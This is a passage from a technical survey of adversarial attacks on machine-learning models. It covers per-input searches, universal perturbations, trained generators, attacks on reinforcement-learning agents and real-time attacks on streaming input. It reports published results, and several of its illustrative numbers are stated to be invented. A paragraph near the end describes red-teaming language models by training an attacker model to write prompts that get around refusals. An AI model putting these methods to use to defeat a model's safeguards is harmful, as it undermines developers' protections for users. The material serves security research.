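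Sarkar and colleagues argue that the ranking is fast because a graphics processor can test all the patches in parallel. This is reasonable for a company testing its own model, which is one of the uses they propose. Parallel testing doesn't help someone attacking a web service, where every picture counts as a query.

Larger patches reduce the number of steps but make the attack much more visible. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, there are only 49 to rank, and the attack takes 114 steps on average. But the average $\ell_2$ norm rises from 2.48 to 63, equivalent to changing every colour value in the picture by about 0.16.

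### When the victim is also an agent

In these attacks, the next state depends on the attacker's action because the attacker chose to build on earlier edits. When the victim acts on what it sees, the next state depends on the attacker's action whether or not the attacker chooses this. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The attacker removes the pedestrian from the camera image, and the car keeps moving. The attacker alters only the image, but this changes the car's true position at the next step.

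Let $s$ be the true state, $s^\dagger$ the false one that the attacker shows the victim, and $\pi_V$ the victim's policy. If $P$ is the transition rule of the victim's environment, the attacker's own transition rule is

$$\tilde{P}(s' \mid s, s^\dagger) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_V(\cdot \mid s^\dagger)}\big[P(s' \mid s, a)\big].$$

The victim chooses its action based on the false state, but the next state depends on that action and the true state. Suppose the car brakes 95% of the time if it detects the pedestrian and 10% of the time if it doesn't, and that braking stops it in time 98% of the time (these numbers are invented). By hiding the pedestrian, the attack lowers the car's chance of stopping in time from about 93% to about 10%.

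The problem reduces to a bandit if the victim is a classifier whose answer doesn't affect which picture comes next. Then $P(s' \mid s, a) = D(s')$ for every answer $a$, so the average on the right of the formula is also $D(s')$, the transition rule that DBAR uses. Whether an attack on a stream of inputs is a bandit problem therefore depends on how the model's output is used. The same image classifier might sort a photo album, where its mistakes don't affect later pictures, or steer a robot, where they do.

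### Why the attacker has to plan

In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) analyse this problem for attackers who can alter the victim's observations, actions or rewards, or the true state of the environment. Earlier researchers had treated attacks on observations as a Markov decision process, and McMahan and colleagues extend this to all four kinds of attack and any combination of them.

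They divide each time step into four smaller steps, and the attacker can interfere once in each. The attacker's state records what has happened so far in the current time step, and its reward can be the negative of the victim's reward. They call the resulting problem a meta-MDP because it describes the interaction between the victim and its environment from the attacker's side. If the victim's policy stays fixed, any optimal policy in the meta-MDP is an optimal attack on that victim.

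Standard planning methods can therefore find the best attack if the attacker knows the environment and the victim's policy. An attacker who knows neither can learn by interacting with them. McMahan and colleagues prove that the computation or the number of samples grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

This guarantee is less useful when the victim sees images, because the size of the problem includes the number of possible observations. There are $256^{7056}$ possible 84-by-84 greyscale images with 256 brightness levels. In practice, attackers use neural networks to approximate the best attack, without a guarantee.

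McMahan and colleagues demonstrate the theory on a 10-by-10 grid with lava in some cells. The victim has 20 steps to walk from one corner to the opposite corner. It earns 1 point when it arrives and 1 for every further step it stays there, and it loses 20 points each time it enters lava. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so the victim earns 3 points without an attack.

The attacker can interfere only in two regions near the other two corners. An attacker who falsifies the victim's view of its own position makes it walk into lava and lowers its total to $-100$, equal to five lava penalties. Directly changing the victim's actions lowers the total to $-160$.

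A victim steered towards lava is unharmed until it reaches the lava, so an attacker who looked only at the immediate loss would see no benefit in the first false observation. The earlier result that an attacker can choose the best perturbation for each input separately no longer holds, because the attacker has to value each perturbation by the states it leads to.

A victim that expects the attack can do well here, because a policy that passes between the two regions still earns 3 points whatever the attacker does. In general, though, the victim's problem is harder than the attacker's. McMahan and colleagues prove that when the attacker can falsify observations, even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to compute, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises a result by Zhang and colleagues that a victim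 may not have one policy that is best from every starting state.

### Separating the plan from the perturbation

An attacker can simplify the problem by first choosing a harmful action for the victim and then finding a perturbation that causes it. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) does this for teams of agents. The attacker's policy uses the same states and transition rule as the team's environment. At each step, the policy picks one team member and a harmful action for it. A separate search then looks for a small change to that member's observation that leads it to choose that action.

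Only the first part, choosing the victim's next action, requires planning. The second part, finding a perturbation that causes that action, is an ordinary targeted attack in which the victim's policy is the classifier and its actions are the labels. Methods that attack one input at a time, such as NES, can therefore still be useful against an agent. The division also makes learning easier, because the planner chooses from a short list of actions instead of thousands of colour values. But the best plan may require an action that no small perturbation can produce, so the planner also has to learn which actions are achievable.

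### Results against game-playing agents

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks that use only the current step with attacks that account for future rewards. It introduces AAT, a transformer that takes recent observations, the victim's actions and its own earlier perturbations, and produces the next perturbation in one pass. AAT learns from recorded attacks, giving more weight to perturbations that did more long-term damage than is typical in the same situation.

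The table shows average scores over ten runs in the Atari game Breakout for two victims, one trained with DQN and one with PPO. Lower scores mean stronger attacks. In the black-box tests, the attackers develop their perturbations on a substitute agent.

| Attack | DQN, white-box | PPO, white-box | DQN, black-box | PPO, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 356 | 427 | 356 | 427 |
| FGSM (current step only) | 34 | 41 | 118 | 130 |
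| PA-AD (future rewards) | 46 | 66 | 98 | 100 |
| AdvRL-GAN (future rewards) | 32 | 38 | 41 | 48 |
| TSGE (future rewards) | 6 | 34 | 44 | 89 |
| AAT (future rewards and history) | 7 | 7 | 28 | 20 |

With white-box access, FGSM cuts both victims' scores by about 90% without any planning, and PA-AD, which uses reinforcement learning, is less effective. An attacker that can mislead the victim at every step has less need to choose when to attack.

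Planning seems to help more in the black-box tests. FGSM leaves the victims with about a third of their normal scores. All the attacks that consider future rewards lower the scores further, and AAT leaves only 5% to 8%. He et al. suggest that gradients from the substitute agent don't match the real victim's decisions well. But the attacks also differ in their networks and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of planning.

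He and colleagues attribute much of AAT's strength to its use of history, because its perturbations form a coherent sequence. McMahan and colleagues show that an optimal attack needs no memory of earlier time steps if the attacker sees the full true state and the victim has no memory either. However, a single frame of Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so history may help AAT fill in missing parts of the state. If the victim remembers several frames, McMahan and colleagues' attacker has to remember them too.

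Sun and colleagues tested how many steps an attacker needs to alter. Their attack, SHIFT, generates realistic false images and doesn't limit the perturbation by a norm. It can attack only a quarter of the steps, those where the victim's best and worst actions differ most in expected future reward. In Pong, where scores run from $-21$ to 21, an undefended DQN agent scored 21 when not attacked. One version of SHIFT reduced this to $-21$ by attacking every step and to $-20.8$ by attacking a quarter of them.

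The same restriction made the attack much weaker in other games. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, SHIFT reduced the score from 34 to 1 when it attacked every step, but only to about 20 when it attacked a quarter of them. In the shooting game Doom, the score fell from 75 to $-354$ when SHIFT attacked every step and to 55 when it attacked a quarter. One explanation is that a Pong player who misjudges the ball as it arrives loses the point whatever it does next, while a victim in the other two games can often recover between attacks.

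## One-step attackers trained on many inputs

Domico and colleagues' agent still makes hundreds of queries for each new picture, even after training on thousands of others. A one-step attacker does all its learning in advance, then produces a complete perturbation for a new picture in one pass, without any queries. Huang and colleagues' context-aware version of DBAR works this way, with success rates of about 50% to 60%. Researchers had already been building one-step attackers since 2016, usually with full access to the target or to substitute models during training.

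### One perturbation for every input

The simplest one-step attacker doesn't look at the picture at all. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, look for a single perturbation $v$ that satisfies

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[M(x+v) \neq M(x)\big] \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\xi$ is the size limit and $1-\delta$ is the share of pictures whose label should change.

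Their algorithm goes through the training pictures one at a time. If adding $v$ already changes a picture's label, it moves on to the next. If not, it finds the smallest further change that would push the perturbed picture over a boundary, adds that change to $v$, and brings $v$ back within the size limit if necessary. It repeats its passes through the pictures until $v$ changes the labels of the desired share of them.

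In the earlier example with three numbers, the model puts numbers between 0 and 3 in class A and all others in class B, and the inputs are 1, $-0.5$ and 2.5. The attacker starts with $v = 0$ and no limit on its size. The boundary nearest to 1 is at 0, so $v$ becomes slightly less than $-1$. This moves $-0.5$ to about $-1.5$, which is still in class B, so the attacker adds a little over 1.5 and $v$ becomes slightly more than 0.5. The new $v$ also moves 2.5 past the boundary at 3.

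On the second pass, the input 1 lands just above 1.5, back in class A, and its nearest boundary is now at 3. The attacker raises $v$ to just over 2, which changes all three labels. No fixed shift could do this with a size limit of 0.9, because the input 1 has to move by more than 1.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of about 0.04. On 50,000 validation images, the perturbations changed between 78% and 94% of the labels across six classifiers. These rates were within two percentage points of those on the training images. For one network, GoogLeNet, 500 training images, too few to cover ImageNet's 1,000 classes, were enough to change more than 30% of the validation labels.

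These rates include label changes on images the model had already misclassified, so they are not quite comparable to most attack success rates.

A fixed perturbation can work so well because it can send many different pictures to the same wrong class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that most of the altered images ended up in a few "dominant" classes, and suggest that these classes take up large regions of the input space. Moving many pictures in one direction can therefore put them in the same region.

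Any attacker that reads its input has to beat this baseline to justify the extra work. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* reports that its fixed perturbation can outperform even a rival method that constructs a separate adversarial example for each image. The best perturbation for each image can't be worse than a fixed one of the same size, so the rival method must have failed to find better perturbations.

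Because the pattern is fixed, a defender can also look for it. *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) trains a network that removes such patterns before the picture reaches the classifier. But an attacker can easily make new ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the training images five times and got five perturbations that were nearly at right angles to one another. When they retrained one classifier on perturbed images, a newly computed perturbation still changed 76% of the classifier's labels, down from 94% before retraining.

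### Generators that read the input

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, train a neural network $g_\theta$ that takes a picture and returns an adversarial version of it. Each network, or ATN, aims for one chosen wrong label $t$. With $f$ for the target's class probabilities, training minimises

$$\sum_i \beta \, L_2\big(g_\theta(x_i),\, x_i\big) + L_2\big(f(g_\theta(x_i)),\; r(f(x_i), t)\big).$$

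The first term keeps the new picture close to the original. The second pushes the target's output towards $r$, an altered copy of its original output. To make $r$, the attacker sets the chosen label's probability to 1.5 times the current highest probability, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose the model gives "panda" 0.6, "bear" 0.3 and "bus" 0.1, and the attacker wants "bus". The attacker raises the "bus" score to 0.9 and divides all three scores by their new total of 1.8, which gives targets of about 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50. The attacking network is therefore trained to make the model rank "bus" first and keep "panda" second, which Baluja and Fischer expect to require smaller changes to the image than removing all evidence of the panda.

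They tested two designs against an ImageNet classifier, using 1,000 validation images. In the first, the network redraws the whole image. The best of these networks made the classifier label 92% of the images "soccer ball". The training objective penalises large changes but sets no firm limit on their size, so this rate isn't comparable to the rates for attacks that have a limit.

In the second design, the network outputs only a perturbation. One such network succeeded on 86% of the images when the chosen label was "zebra" and on none when it was "volcano". Baluja and Fischer noticed that both networks they built this way had learned to "mostly ignore the input" and add nearly the same pattern to every image, so the generators were in effect producing universal perturbations.

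Lack of capacity is unlikely to be the reason, because one of the two networks had 234 million parameters. Training was short, at 6,400 batches of 20 pictures, and a pattern that helps on every picture is probably the easiest thing to learn first. A network that receives a picture doesn't necessarily use it. A simple test is to add the perturbation made for one picture to a different picture. If the success rate barely drops, the network has learned a universal perturbation.

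ATNs also transferred poorly. On handwritten digits, one set of ATNs made the classifier they were trained against give the chosen label 82.5% of the time, but four other classifiers did so only 8% to 29% of the time. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also lists the need for a separate network for each target label as a limitation. Still, Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, adapted the design to untargeted attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ limit and took second place in that category of an attack competition.

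Baluja and Fischer trained their networks with the target's gradients, but noted that an attacker without access to those gradients could train with a policy gradient, using the target's output as the reward signal. Context-aware DBAR trains this way using only labels.

AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced, adds a second network called a discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell altered pictures from unaltered ones, while the generator learns to fool both the discriminator and the target. The generator $G$ minimises

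$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0,\; \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big).$$

The first term falls as the target moves towards the wrong label, and the second falls as the altered pictures become harder to detect. The third penalises only perturbations whose $\ell_2$ norm exceeds $c$.

AdvGAN succeeded 98.3% of the time on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3. The rate was 91.1% without the discriminator and 86.2% with an objective similar to Baluja and Fischer's. Excluding training, AdvGAN took under 0.01 seconds to produce 1,000 adversarial examples, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an optimisation-based attack.

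For a black-box target, Xiao and colleagues trained the generator against a local copy of the target. When they trained the copy only on the target's outputs for ordinary pictures, the attack succeeded on just 10% of pictures against a CIFAR-10 ResNet. They raised the success rate to 79% by alternating between training the generator and updating the copy with the target's outputs for the generator's latest pictures. Training the generator this way requires many queries to the target, although none are needed once it is finished.

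### A distribution for each input

ATNs and AdvGAN give one answer for each picture, so an attacker whose first attempt fails has nothing else to try. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, instead learn a distribution of perturbations for each picture. Their method, CG-Attack, writes a perturbation as

$$\eta = g_{x,\phi}(\mu + \sigma \odot z_0), \qquad z_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

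The function $g$ is a normalizing flow, the kind of noise-reshaping network that AdvFlow uses, but it also takes the picture $x$ as input. A flow can learn which changes to the colour values work well together, whereas DBAR's policy draws each change independently.

To train the flow, Feng and colleagues first define the distribution they want it to match:

$$p_E(\eta \mid x) \propto \exp\big(-\lambda\, \mathcal{L}(\eta, x)\big).$$

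The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is zero for a successful perturbation within the size limit. For an unsuccessful one, it is the true label's lead over the closest competing label. With $\lambda = 1$, a perturbation with a loss of 0 is about 7.4 times as likely under the target distribution as one with a loss of 2. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from this distribution to the flow's, which measures their mismatch and is zero only when they are the same.

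Feng and colleagues estimate the mismatch by scoring random perturbations on their own models, so they don't need a collection of existing adversarial examples. The objective also discourages the flow from settling on a single perturbation. If many perturbations would fool the model, the flow has to cover all of them to match $p_E$, which gives the attacker alternatives when the first one fails.

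The attacker then keeps the flow's parameters $\phi$ fixed and draws a perturbation for the new picture. If the perturbation fails, the attacker uses more queries to adjust $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the centre and width of the noise. Feng and colleagues assume that $\phi$ is similar for different classifiers, while $\mu$ and $\sigma$ may need to change for each target and picture.

They attacked four CIFAR-10 classifiers with perturbations limited to a size of about 0.03, using the other three classifiers for training each time. The success rate was at least 99.9% on all four and the median number of queries was 1, so the first perturbation usually worked. The mean ranged from 30 to 82 queries because the remaining pictures needed many more. On the classifier with a mean of 82, the pictures that needed more than one query averaged at least 160.

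The first guess was much less useful in harder tasks. When the attacker wanted every picture labelled "airplane", the median number of queries rose to between 421 and 621.

CG-Attack, trained on ordinary models, succeeded on 58.5% of the images against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. SignHunter, a search method with no training, succeeded on 58.1% but needed an average of 986 queries, compared with 790 for CG-Attack. Training CG-Attack on another adversarially trained model raised its success rate to 64.3%. Training therefore helps the attacker most when the training models resemble the target.

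### What prediction loses

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes a general form of this approach. Many problems ask for the solution $y$ that minimises a function $f(y; x)$, where the context $x$ changes from one problem to the next. Instead of solving each problem separately, one can train a model $\hat{y}_\theta$ to predict solutions by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)}\big[f(\hat{y}_\theta(x);\, x)\big].$$

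"Amortised" means that the work of training is spread over all the later problems. In an attack, $x$ is the picture, $y$ is the perturbation and $f$ is the attacker's loss.

Amos points out that ordinary optimisation is a special case. If $p(x)$ puts all its probability on one context and the model's parameters are the solution itself, training the model is the same as solving that one problem. Huang and colleagues' context-free attack is likewise a special case of their context-aware attack.

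Prediction can be far faster than optimisation. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network produces 1,024 solutions in 0.4 milliseconds, while finding solutions of the same quality from scratch would take 8 seconds. Amos says prediction tends to work best when solutions follow a learnable pattern and have at most hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A perturbation for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which is within that range, but one for a full-size ImageNet picture has 268,203, which is far above it.

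Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured how much quality this kind of prediction loses. A variational autoencoder learns to represent each image by a short code. One part of it, the encoder, predicts a distribution over codes for each image. Cremer and colleagues split the encoder's shortfall into two parts:

$$\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q] = \underbrace{\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{amortisation gap}}.$$

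Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the score that training maximises, which can't exceed $\log p(x)$. The encoder predicts $q$, and $q^*$ is the best distribution of the same type for that image. The approximation gap exists because even the best simple distribution may not fit the true posterior. The amortisation gap is the score lost by predicting the distribution instead of optimising it for each image.

To estimate $q^*$, they optimised the distribution for each image separately until it stopped improving. The amortisation gap's share of the total shortfall was larger on harder images, rising from 48% on MNIST to 58% on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, and 72% on a simplified version of CIFAR-10. These percentages don't carry over to attack success rates, but an attacker's shortfall can be split in the same way. Both versions of DBAR use the same type of distribution, so they share the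 approximation gap, and only the context-aware version has an amortisation gap.

For an attacker, the loss from prediction splits further, into the three parts described earlier. Let $G(\theta)$ be the average difference between the best reward available for each input and the reward that a policy with parameters $\theta$ earns. If training ends with parameters $\hat\theta$, the loss on new inputs is

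$$G_{\text{new}}(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{\min_\theta G_{\text{train}}(\theta)}_{\text{limits of the network}} + \underbrace{G_{\text{train}}(\hat\theta) - \min_\theta G_{\text{train}}(\theta)}_{\text{imperfect training}} + \underbrace{G_{\text{new}}(\hat\theta) - G_{\text{train}}(\hat\theta)}_{\text{failure on new inputs}}.$$

The first term vanishes for an unrestricted policy, as the interchange theorem showed.

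Suppose a perfect search run separately on each picture would fool the target on 95% of both the training pictures and new ones. Suppose also that the best policy the network can represent fools the target on 90% of the training pictures, while the trained policy fools it on 80% of them and 70% of the new ones. Of the 25 percentage points lost, 5 come from the network's limits, 10 from imperfect training, and 10 from the trained policy's weaker performance on new pictures.

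A larger network can reduce the first loss, but it can also make failure on new inputs worse. Cremer and colleagues enlarged their encoder and cut the amortisation gap on Fashion-MNIST from 4.22 to 3.09 nats. They measured the gap on training images, so their figures leave out failure on new inputs. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an encoder with too much capacity generalises poorly and proposes restricting that capacity.

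Universal perturbations are an extreme case of such a restriction because they can't adapt to the input at all. Even so, the fooling rate of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' perturbations fell by at most two percentage points on new images.

### A generator against separate searches

Xiao and colleagues compared AdvGAN with separate searches for each input on an MNIST classifier, which its developers had adversarially trained and published as a challenge to attackers. All the attacks were white-box, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under each attack, so lower is better for the attacker. For FGSM and PGD, the table uses the better of two versions.

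| Attack | Method | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One gradient step per input | 95.23% |
| PGD | Repeated gradient steps per input | 93.66% |
| Opt. | Full optimisation per input | 91.69% |
| AdvGAN | One pass through a trained generator | 88.93% |

The generator beat every separate search. Its amortisation gap can't be negative when measured from the best perturbation for each input, so the searches must have missed successful perturbations that the generator found. Amos mentions this possibility. A gradient-based search can get stuck on one problem, while a model trained on many problems can use what it learned from the others.

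The result doesn't show that generators are stronger in general. It comes from a single classifier and from search methods available in 2018, and PGD improves with more steps and more random starting points. The attacks had the same size limit but used different amounts of computation, since AdvGAN trained in advance and the others did all their computation separately for each input.

A better way to measure the gap is to start a separate search from the generator's perturbation. Any improvement the search finds is one that prediction missed, although a weak search can underestimate the gap.

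### Between prediction and search

*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) suggests using an encoder network to supply a starting point, which an optimiser then refines for each input. The same procedure also makes a good attack. Amos calls a model "fully amortized" if it never uses the objective after training and "semi-amortized" if it does. For a black-box attacker, using the objective means querying the target model.

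Attacks can divide the work in several ways:

| Attack | Shared across inputs | Searched for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | The perturbation | Nothing |
| ATN, AdvGAN | A network that outputs the perturbation | Nothing |
| CG-Attack | A flow that shapes the noise | The noise's centre and width |
| NATTACK with a learned start | A network that suggests the starting mean | The final mean |
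| MetaAttack | A network that guesses gradients | The perturbation, and corrections to the network |
| Domico and colleagues' agent, RLAB | A policy for choosing edits | The sequence of edits |
| RIBA | Nothing | The whole distribution |

According to Feng and colleagues, the network that predicts NATTACK's starting point learns from substitute models by regression. Regression works poorly when an input has several good solutions. In the example with numbers, the input 1.5 is equally far from both boundaries, so it can move by $-1.5$ or $+1.5$. If the training data contain both equally often, the network minimises its squared error by predicting their average, 0, and a search that starts from 0 gains nothing from the training.

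An attacker can avoid this by training the network on the attack's loss instead of on past solutions. The attacker can also include the search itself in training, so that the network learns starting points from which the search succeeds in a few steps. Amos cites evidence from variational autoencoders that this works better than training the starting point on its own. Including the search takes more compute, because the attacker has to differentiate through every step of it.

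MetaAttack predicts a direction instead of a starting point. Its network is trained on gradients from models the attacker owns, then predicts the gradient for a new picture. Every few steps of the attack, the attacker measures part of the true gradient with queries and uses the result to train the network further.

In Feng and colleagues' tests on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, MetaAttack needed 363 queries on average, compared with 767 for NATTACK and 82 for CG-Attack. But SignHunter, which estimates only the signs of the gradient and learns nothing in advance, needed 135. All four succeeded on at least 99.6% of the images. So an attack that learns across inputs can need more queries than a well-designed search that doesn't.

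An attacker can also learn the search rule. Amos describes networks that take the previous steps and the current gradient as input and output the next step. Domico and colleagues' agent and Sarkar and colleagues' RLAB apply this idea to black-box attacks. Square Attack shrinks its squares on a fixed schedule, and an attacker could instead learn this schedule from many pictures.

### The same choice for language models

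Red-teamers look for prompts that make a language model answer requests its developer wants it to refuse. They can search separately for each request, rewording the prompt and keeping the changes that bring the model closer to answering. Or they can train an attacker model on many requests, so that it can write a prompt for a new request in a single attempt. The attacker model can fall short for the same reasons as an image generator, for example when a new request differs too much from those in training. It can also learn one trick that works for almost every request and use it every time, much as Baluja and Fischer's networks added the same pattern to every picture. One such trick may be enough to show that the target is vulnerable, but testers who want to find many different weaknesses also have to reward the attacker model for variety.

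## Attacks on live input

Generators such as AdvGAN make no queries for a new input. Huang and colleagues claim that context-aware DBAR can attack in real time because it doesn't make any either. But "real time" can mean that the attacker makes no queries once the input arrives, finishes computing before a deadline, or starts changing the input before all of it has arrived.

A context-aware policy can meet a deadline if its network runs fast enough, but it can't start until the input is complete, because it takes a whole input and returns a perturbation for all of it. To attack a spoken command with DBAR's policy, the attacker would need the complete recording, and by then the speaker has finished and it is too late to add noise.

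An attacker may have to start before the whole input has arrived, depending on what the program treats as one input. If the program labels each video frame separately, the attacker can look at an entire frame before choosing its perturbation. A program that labels five-second clips at 30 frames per second receives each input as 150 frames, and an attacker who waits for the last frame can change only that one. Some attackers can also delay the input. Someone who controls the connection between a camera and a computer can hold a frame back for a few milliseconds, but someone who plays noise through a loudspeaker can't hold back another person's voice.

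### Meeting a deadline

Suppose an attacker intercepts video at 30 frames per second and must pass on each frame before the next one arrives, which leaves 33.3 milliseconds. Suppose also that one pass through the attacker's network takes 5 milliseconds and one query to the target takes 20. (Both times are assumptions.)

A trained generator finishes 28 milliseconds before the deadline. RIBA needs an average of 107 queries on CIFAR-10, which take 2.14 seconds when sent one after another, and 64 more frames arrive in that time. Each query would have to take no more than 0.31 milliseconds to meet the deadline. Sending perturbations in batches of 64 cuts the number of calls to 13, but these would still take 260 milliseconds even if the target answered a batch as quickly as a single image.

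The attacker could search for each frame's perturbation in parallel and produce 30 perturbations per second, but each would still be ready about two seconds late. The delay might not matter if the camera is watching an empty corridor, but a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves nearly 30 metres in that time.

*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) measured how long white-box attacks take against agents that play Atari games at 60 frames per second. The attacker's deadline is the time between frames minus the time the agent needs to respond. For a DQN agent playing Pong, this leaves 16.3 milliseconds.

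| Attack | Computation before the game | Computation during the game |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | None | 1.3 ms for each state |
| OSFW | None | 5.3 s for each game |
| UAP-S | 36 s | 0.027 ms for each state |
| UAP-O | 138 s | 0.027 ms for each state |

OSFW averages gradients over the first states of a game to compute a fixed perturbation for the rest of that game. This computation takes about 325 times as long as the deadline allows, so the attacker would have to freeze the game or let many states go by. The attacker computes the universal perturbations UAP-S and UAP-O from one recorded game. The agent's state consists of four frames. UAP-S has a separate pattern for each frame position, while UAP-O adds the same pattern to every frame.

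FGSM easily meets the deadline, but it computes a perturbation for all four frames after the last one arrives, when the agent has already stored the earlier frames in memory. The attacker would have to change those stored frames too, which Tekgul and colleagues rule out because an attacker who could rewrite the agent's memory wouldn't need adversarial perturbations. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because the attacker can add it to each frame as it arrives.

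The attacker loses little by using a fixed pattern in these games. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.01, FGSM and UAP-S both reduced the Pong agent's score from 21 to $-21$, the lowest possible, and UAP-O reduced it to $-19.8$. In Freeway, the score fell from 34 to 0 with FGSM, 2.1 with UAP-S and 4.0 with UAP-O. A fixed pattern can also be harder to defend against. A defence that predicts each frame from earlier ones restored the full Pong score against FGSM but only raised it to 0.7 against UAP-S.

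Atari games are repetitive, however, which favours fixed patterns. Tekgul and colleagues also tested a version of OSFW that averages gradients from a recorded game in advance. It was about as effective as UAP-O on the games, but the same method fooled an ImageNet classifier on at most 30% of images. The original UAP algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled the same type of network on 78%.

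### Giving the search a head start

An attacker who wants a perturbation for the current input can also do part of the search in advance. *ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) divides the attacker's time into an offline budget, before the input arrives, and an online budget, afterwards. It uses both, whereas a universal perturbation uses only the offline budget and an ordinary search uses only the online one.

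Suppose the attacker wants the model to label cats as dogs. Offline, the attacker runs a white-box attack on a set of cat pictures and keeps the perturbation that correlates most strongly with the others. When a new cat picture arrives, PGD starts from this perturbation instead of zero or random noise. The attacker stores one perturbation for each class, so they must know the class of the new picture to choose the right starting point. The offline part is therefore a very simple context-aware policy.

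Guesmi and colleagues report that ROOM is much faster than ordinary PGD. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.03, ROOM reached 60% success at 200 frames per second, or 5 milliseconds per frame, while PGD reached 60% at 1.4 frames per second. On ImageNet, ROOM reached 60% at 16 frames per second and PGD at 0.625. At 62.5 milliseconds per ImageNet picture, ROOM would miss the 33-millisecond deadline in the example above, although it might meet the deadline on a faster processor.

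The benefit appears much smaller in their own tests with a fixed number of gradient steps. The table shows the CIFAR-10 model's remaining accuracy, so lower is better for the attacker.

| Starting point | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 71.7% | 40.9% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Random noise | 62.1% | 32.3% | 8.8% | 0% |
| ROOM's pattern | 48.8% | 26.5% | 6.7% | 0% |

One step from ROOM's pattern is less effective than two steps from zero, so starting from the pattern helps less than one extra step would, which can't explain a 140-fold gain in speed. In another comparison with the same perturbation limit, ordinary PGD succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images at 12 frames per second, which is hard to reconcile with a maximum of 1.4 frames per second at 60% success. Starting from ROOM's pattern probably does help on CIFAR-10, but only modestly. It helped more on MNIST,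 where five steps from the pattern did about as much damage as ten from random noise.

These success rates also count any wrong label as a success, even though the attack targets a specific one. ROOM still needs the whole image before its online search can begin.

### When only part of the input has arrived

Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, consider a single input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ that arrives one part at a time. The attacker adds $r_t$ to part $t$, and this perturbation can depend only on earlier parts:

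$$r_t = \begin{cases} g(x_1, \ldots, x_{t-d-1}) & \text{if } t > d+1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $g$ is the attacker's policy and $d$ is the delay caused by processing the input and playing the perturbation. Digital audio often contains 16,000 measurements per second, so a delay of 0.01 seconds is 160 measurements. The noise the attacker adds to measurement 8,000 can then depend only on the first 7,839 measurements.

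Gong and colleagues treat this as a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the attacker sees only part of the state. The attacker observes the input so far, and the action is the perturbation for a part that will arrive shortly. The reward at the end is 1 if the label has changed and 0 if not, minus a penalty for how noticeable the perturbation is.

They leave the transition rule unspecified, but the state could contain the whole recording, most of it still hidden, and the noise added so far. The attacker's noise doesn't change what the speaker says next. The problem is still sequential because the attacker receives information gradually and can't take back noise that has already played. If the attacker had the whole recording in advance, choosing all the noise at once would be a one-step problem, as in DBAR.

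An attacker who waits longer knows more about the input but has less of it left to change. Suppose a speaker will say one of two equally likely words, each of which needs a different noise, and the attacker has to choose one moment to begin. These probabilities are invented:

| Share of the word heard | Attacker guesses the word | Right noise works on the rest | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
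| 0% | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| 20% | 75% | 85% | 64% |
| 40% | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| 60% | 98% | 40% | 39% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The best time to start is about a third of the way through the word, or a little earlier. An attacker who updates the noise continuously can do better than any single row by starting with noise that helps a little against both words, then adapting it to the right one.

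The attacker has to treat two recordings the same way until they differ. At each moment, the attacker therefore chooses something like a universal perturbation for all the continuations still possible. Before the speaker starts, this is a universal perturbation in the usual sense, and it becomes more specific as the attacker hears more.

The theorem about matching separate searches no longer applies, because these policies aren't decomposable. While two recordings still sound identical, the attacker can't use a different policy for each. So even with an unlimited network and perfect training, an attacker who hears the input as it arrives may do worse than one who searches with the complete recording.

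### Learning from an offline attack

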